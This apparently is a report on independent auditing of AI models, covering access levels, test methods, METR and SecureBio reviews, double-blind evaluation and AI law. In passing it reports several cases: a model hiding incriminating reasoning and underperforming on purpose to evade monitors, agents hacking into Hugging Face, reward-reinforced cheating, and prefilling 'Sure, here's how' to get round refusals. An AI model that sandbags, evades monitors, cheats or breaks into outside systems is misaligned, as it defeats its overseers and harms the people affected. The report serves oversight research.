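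| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over how the model samples words, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Non-public settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

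Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. That can mean best practice (what developers generally accept), the state of the art (which goes further) or still more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They think developers could provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access, the core of AL3, on a closed model.

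A developer could dispute one step in Charnock and colleagues' reading of AL1. The Code explicitly requires access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and to their written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues extend this requirement to testing before release because the costs and security risks are probably similar. The 20-day period has more direct support, since the Code describes at least that long as appropriate for most evaluations.

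The Code's access rules and the three access levels address severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they suit an audit of everyday habits less well. The Code's rules probably would not cover a habit like overconfidence about tax law. Even AL3 does not list the reward models or their scores, which OpenAI needed to trace its models' mentions of goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality.

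### The argument against relying on black-box access

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more than questions and answers. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A model's answers alone rarely support general conclusions about it, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs.
2. Black-box tests can give unreliable results.
3. They reveal little about why a model fails, so they are of limited help in correcting it.
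4. Methods that use a model's internals are often more effective, and can show whether it does the right thing for the right reason.

Later evidence supports the first three. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models admit to being AI, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in their answers than the choice of model. Counting the mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers could not have shown why it mentioned them.

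Results from AuditBench suggest that access to a model's internals is not yet a reliable way to find what black-box tests miss. On its models with planted behaviours, the most successful tool was a black-box one, text completion with a helper model, while tools for reading internals often distracted the auditing agent. Black-box access is not sufficient, though, since the agent still missed the behaviour in 42% of audits. Access to training data may be a more valuable addition than access to internals, since all three successful teams in the 2025 auditing game relied on it.

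Auditors may have more reason to look inside models as the models' written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading this reasoning.

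### What "black-box" includes

AuditBench's three best tools depend on control over the raw text the model receives. The auditor has the model continue a document, write the user's next message, or finish an answer whose opening words the auditor chose. The usual commercial interface accepts only messages labelled by speaker and adds the markers between them itself, which rules out the first two. Anthropic used to let programmers write the opening words of Claude's answers, but withdrew that option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers have some reason to be wary of such tools, because starting an answer with a phrase like "Sure, here's how" is a well-known way to get round a refusal.

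Without these tools, an auditor can only chat with the model. In AuditBench, ordinary chat found the planted behaviours much less often than text completion with a helper did. If follow-up tests separate right guesses from wrong ones without error, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 50% suspicion of a hidden behaviour only to 39% with chat, compared with 30% with text completion. The difference may be smaller for commercial assistants, since no tool did much better than chat on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers can use all three tools.

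Invited testers may also have only black-box access, but they can test versions of a model that the public never sees. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and provided a "railfree" version of the model, which had not learned to refuse. One task was to get DNA sequences past the screening software that commercial suppliers use. The version intended for release refused, which is all a member of the public would have learned from trying the task. The railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

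Auditors who can test different versions of a model can also find changes that aren't visible in the finished product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its filters off, rarely refused the screening task, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused it. Every version with the full safeguards still refused, so tests of the public product would have missed the change. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio found the change by testing the model with one layer of protection removed, without needing access to its internals.

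An audit of flattery or favouritism needs different versions of the model. A version without safety training may treat users differently from the released one, so the auditor also needs the actual product, with its system prompt, memory and tools.

### What developers tell auditors

Developers often tell auditors little about the model they are testing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it reported that it had limited access to information about the model and that its tests could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites this as evidence that testing through an API is not enough.

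OpenAI told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals no trade secrets, and an auditor whose results were badly wrong would find out because the developer could not truthfully make it. But it doesn't cover anything the auditor did not test. If METR had not measured flattery, OpenAI could truthfully make the same statement whether its own tests had found a lot of flattery or none. Charnock and colleagues suggest several fuller forms of disclosure, from a description of the developer's methods to complete test reports and transcripts.

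Auditors may also agree not to examine the cause of a behaviour. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators reviewed the incident for METR, spending six days at OpenAI and using about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, said that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause. The training-run assessments that Apollo Research has proposed would give an auditor the records needed to check that account.

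### Four business days

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). Where relevant, the standard also recommends that auditors receive the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and a list of known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune a model, auditors should be able to do so too.

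SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and applies it to its own work. SecureBio asks developers for model versions as close as possible to the release version, and for others without filters or safety training. In its public reports, it states which versions it tested, for how long, and whether it considers this access insufficient for any part of the assessment. A developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable results.

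OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio's disclosure cites AEF-1's statement that independent evaluations often need at least 20.

Other evaluations have been almost as short. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

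Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but usually lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. This especially limits auditors looking for unknown habits, who may need the first round of questions just to learn what to ask next. If each round takes two days, a four-day audit allows only two rounds.

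SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and received updated versions on 6 November. Its final report was due on 13 November, four days before the public release. The assessment took 15 weekdays, still fewer than 20. If SecureBio had had only four days, it could not have tested the updated versions and confirmed that the model now refused the screening task.

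AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on 20 days may get none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, so readers could at least see how limited its assessment was. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees.

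### Researchers without an invitation

Uninvited researchers test models through accounts that the developer can close. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service and their enforcement deter honest research as well as misuse. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot responds to users in crisis may send it thousands of messages about self-harm, and software that looks for misuse may not recognise them as research. Some companies had programmes for approved researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these too limited and too dependent on the companies to replace independent access.

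One proposal is for developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and a technical one, which is a promise not to close their accounts for that research. The main difficulty is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. A developer could let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal to those whose accounts it closes.

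*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws that researchers find, and company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. It also calls for a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected, since a flaw in one company's model may also exist in others. For behavioural tendencies, the form could include the details another researcher needs to check the report, such as the model version.

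Companies already had a model for rewarding outside researchers in bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new methods of bypassing Claude's safeguards across many subjects. That offer would not have covered a finding that Claude gave Anthropic's staff kinder feedback than other users, even though such a finding might matter more to ordinary customers.

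Cost is another obstacle. An auditor needs 3,000 conversations for a good chance of finding a habit that appears once in 1,000. At five cents each, they would cost $150. If the habit appears only when the model works as an agent, and each task costs $2, the same search would cost $6,000 for one model and $60,000 for ten. These prices are illustrative, but free use of a company's products is valuable to an auditor who has to run this many tests. METR has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on these products.

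Researchers also lose access when a company replaces or withdraws a model. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, so an outsider with a better test for flattery cannot now try it on that version. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to models after newer ones replace them, so that other researchers can repeat earlier tests. A developer could keep old versions available only to researchers if it considered them unsuitable for the public.

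### Developers' objections

Developers accept some outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI companies, says such testing can help confirm safety claims and add expertise and independence. But the Forum recommends it "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's judgement.

One reason for caution is that access can expose trade secrets. An outsider with enough token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. An auditor who works for several companies might also reveal what it learned at one to another, even unintentionally. Developers can require confidentiality agreements, issue temporary accounts, record what the auditor does, or let the auditor read documents only on their premises. These measures make deliberate leaks easier to trace, but the auditor may still remember useful ideas.

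Security is a more serious concern for white-box access. Someone who copied a model's weights could publish them or remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study a model in a secure room, or analyse it without being able to copy it. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts, including people from leading AI companies. According to its publisher, the British defence think tank RUSI, one of the paper's main recommendations is that security concerns should not prevent safety-critical evaluations.

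Outside testing also takes staff time, because the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise access. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using a standard such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations. Testing can also delay a release, which is harder to avoid. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 53 weekdays later, so 20 days of testing would take more than a third of that time. If the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the results may not apply to the version it releases. Starting early and retesting updated versions, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, reduces both problems.

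### Testing on the developer's machines

Auditors need to keep test questions private because a developer that sees the questions in a test for flattery can train the model to pass that test without making it less flattering in general. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private for this reason and forbids companies to train on any of them. But an auditor who tests a closed model through its API normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them.

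In August 2026 Google tried to get around this with a test in which it could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner.

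Secrecy alone would not be enough, because either side could supply a program that leaks the other's material. MINT Research describes how the pilot was designed to prevent this:

1. Each side submits its code and hides the parts that contain trade secrets.
2. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
3. Both sides approve the code.
4. The hardware provides evidence that the enclave is running that code and nothing else.
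5. The encrypted questions and weights go in, and the results go only to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. It then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The 2026 pilot was therefore the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

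It fell short of the full design in two ways. Running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with some proprietary code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the evidence about what the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust Google to some extent. The model fitted on a single processor, whereas larger models need many.

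The pilot protected the questions but gave AVERI no view of the model's internals. The same approach might allow access to them if both sides approved a program that analysed the model's internal activity and returned only the results. Auditors would still find it hard to improvise, because new code would need checking and approval before it could run. According to MINT Research, the technical report on the pilot puts the computing overhead below 5% and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main burden. That work would leave an auditor with four business days little time to question the model.

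## Who auditors answer to, and what law requires

An auditor with good access may still lack permission to publish its findings, or have reasons to soften them. An audit's independence depends partly on who pays for it, who chooses the auditor, who sets the scope, and who can block publication. An audit may be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic had the right to block one of its reviews.

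### Why all four questions matter

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

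The choice of auditor would matter even if every auditor were honest. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden tendency, a clean result from an auditor who finds 90% of such tendencies lowers that chance to 9%, but a clean result from an auditor who finds 30% lowers it only to 41%. A developer can announce either result as "independent auditors found nothing". Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

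An audit report can be true but misleading because of its scope. If a developer asks an auditor only about biological weapons, the auditor may correctly report finding no problem, even if the model flatters every user.

Control over publication distorts the public record. If a share b of audits find a serious fault, and developers block a share v of those reports, then

share of published reports that describe a serious fault = b(1 − v) / (1 − bv)

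If 40 of 100 audits find a serious fault and developers block half of those 40 reports, the public sees 80 reports, 20 of which describe a serious fault. The rate of serious faults then appears to be 25% instead of 40%. If auditors may disclose that they did an audit but could not publish it, readers know that 20 reports are missing and can guess why.

### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

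METR gets most of its funding from donations and refuses them from employees of leading AI companies. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises those companies. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

METR needs developers' cooperation. Developers let it use their models for free, which it could partly replace by paying, and give it access to unreleased models and internal data that it could not buy elsewhere. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three examined open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without company involvement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with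 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies shaped the process.

METR has nevertheless criticised a company it audits. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access, which suggests that a company won't necessarily drop an auditor who criticises it, though this is only one case.

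Readers can't judge a redaction without knowing what it removed. In March 2026 Anthropic let METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed the public version's redactions on four criteria: how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material was important. The last criterion is the most useful to outsiders, because removing a single sentence could change what a reader should conclude more than removing 50 pages of technical detail would.

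### The reviews of October and November 2026

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed considerably within a few weeks. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the company's August report. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. It did neither, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. This is reassuring about the editing, but the reviewers may still have written more cautiously from the start because Anthropic had a veto.

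METR published two more reviews on 5 November, after spending about 11 weeks with data on unreleased models, training and computing power. According to METR's description of the process, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also held about 15 staff interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

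Anthropic could not veto that conclusion, but it could redact any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

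According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently but can't now examine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

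The other November review compared Anthropic's public statement from August with its private account. Brinsa (2026) describes both in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

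In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

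Neither review was about flattery or bias, but an undisclosed tendency could produce the same kind of gap. A developer might write that its model "rarely" gives in to users when the rate in its private tests was 9%. The claim would be defensible, and only an auditor who had seen both the claim and the test results could tell that it was misleading.

The redaction terms would also work badly for a behavioural audit. If the developer could redact the situations in which a tendency occurs by calling them confidential, the auditor might be able to warn only that the model sometimes favours certain users, and nobody could test that warning.

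### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down and proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) connects this arrangement with Amodei's pledge. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

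METR's publication terms are better than those of the earlier reviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

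METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

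METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. The exclusion of customer data is the most serious for auditing everyday tendencies. If it covers people's conversations with Claude, METR can't examine the best evidence of how often a tendency affects users, unless Anthropic's staff run the analysis for it.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer in subject to an audit of side effects. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. But Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a new joint product for companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, which means that an evaluator should not hold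 shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a consultant who found that Claude tells managers what they want to hear would be criticising something that colleagues are selling to managers.

Giving auditors access like an employee's is easiest to justify for behaviour that arose during training. The evidence is in the records that Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess, such as checkpoints and logs of repairs. An outsider who has to request each document must already know it exists, whereas an employee can see a strange graph in a meeting and ask about it.

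The usual objection to embedding evaluators is that they come to side with their hosts. They eat with the people whose work they judge, depend on them for explanations, absorb their assumptions and may hope to join them. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But when David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis, he found its staff too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors also had legal authority, whereas METR's team works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

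Defenders of embedding reply that outside auditors see too little for their independence to be worth much. METR's experience supports them. Its understanding of what might slow down Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information, so with less time and data, it could have settled on a view it later abandoned. Nobody without inside access could have compared the two versions of the August report, either.

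The objection supports adding safeguards more than it supports keeping auditors out. An auditing body could rotate its embedded staff, bar them from working for the host for some years afterwards, and have colleagues who have never worked there challenge their drafts. METR's October and November reviews don't test the new terms, because both projects began under earlier ones. A better test will be whether Anthropic lets the embedded team stay after it reports something the company badly wants to keep quiet.

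### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make this explicit. Each level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what the auditor receives. The last column of the table applies the assurance levels to a model that flatters its users, a tendency its system card does not mention.

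| Level | How the audit works | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system | The model flatters users in the situations tested, and the card omits this. Whether the company knew is mostly a matter of its word |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Internal tests or messages show that staff knew before launch. If they show nothing, the company may have kept back the relevant ones |
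| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks the full range of relevant systems and processes | Staff probably did not know, because the auditor has checked that the records are reasonably complete |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion | The company did not conceal the tendency |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's embedded team has some features of AAL-2, such as access to extensive private information and the ability to examine the company's practices as well as its models.

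Higher assurance levels mainly protect more against a dishonest developer, not against a tendency that nobody has noticed. A company could open every file to an AAL-4 auditor and still not know that its model treats some users worse than others, because no one had tested for it. The auditor could correctly rule out concealment and still be wrong to call the model fair. To find the tendency, the auditor would need the tests described in earlier sections, which have modest success rates.

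The proposal would at least let auditors examine a model's everyday habits, because its four categories of risk include unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm the user, and social effects, such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that was too lenient with its clients. The public would see summaries or redacted reports, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full reports.

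### What law and pledges require

No law or pledge in the table plainly requires a developer to tell the public about a habit like flattery.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover everyday tendencies? | Is an outside audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, only catastrophic risks | No |
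| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Only partly | No, but the European Commission can order its own evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Only where they contribute to a systemic risk | Usually, for developers who sign |
| White House accord | Pledge of September 2026 | It does not single them out | Signatories promise outside audits or evaluations, but no law compels them |
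| Paris Call | Pledge of November 2026 | It does not single them out | No, outside testing is only "where appropriate" |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments that states how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. In 2024, the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

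SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the tendencies that auditors have measured. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by routes such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A flattering model that encouraged thousands of people, one by one, to make bad decisions would not qualify, however large the total harm. The law directly addresses one kind of behaviour by requiring a developer to report to the state if a model deceives it to get around its controls, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

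New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, try to make them fail, and reduce "systemic" risks, but developers may do all of this themselves. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. In that case the Commission, rather than the developer, would choose the auditor and set the scope. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

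Two other parts of the Act might apply to everyday tendencies. Developers of general-purpose models must give the businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A known tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objects could well count as a limitation, though developers owe this information to business customers and not to the public. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but ordinary flattery would rarely meet that test.

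Developers who sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists tendencies that could contribute to a systemic risk, including deception, discriminatory bias and making things up. Flattery could therefore matter under the Code if it helped a model manipulate large numbers of people, but not merely because it led the model to give users bad advice.

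The Code is also the nearest thing to a compulsory outside audit. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched in good time and found no qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but can propose another way to do so.

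In the United States, the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge still lets each company choose its auditor. Anthropic could meet it by using METR's embedded team or a reviewer in Anthropic's lowest tier, who needs permission to publish. The accord's value will depend heavily on which of these arrangements the other signatories copy.

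Fewer of the leading developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November. Its signatories are six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, the United States or China, according to The Next Web. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A model that has become more flattering since its last update is unlikely to trigger an alert.

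Ordinary consumer law may do more about such a model than any of these rules. State attorneys general, for example, have demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy. Consumer law works best against a company that has made a claim. If a developer advertises its assistant as candid when its own tests show otherwise, a prosecutor can quote the advertisement as evidence.
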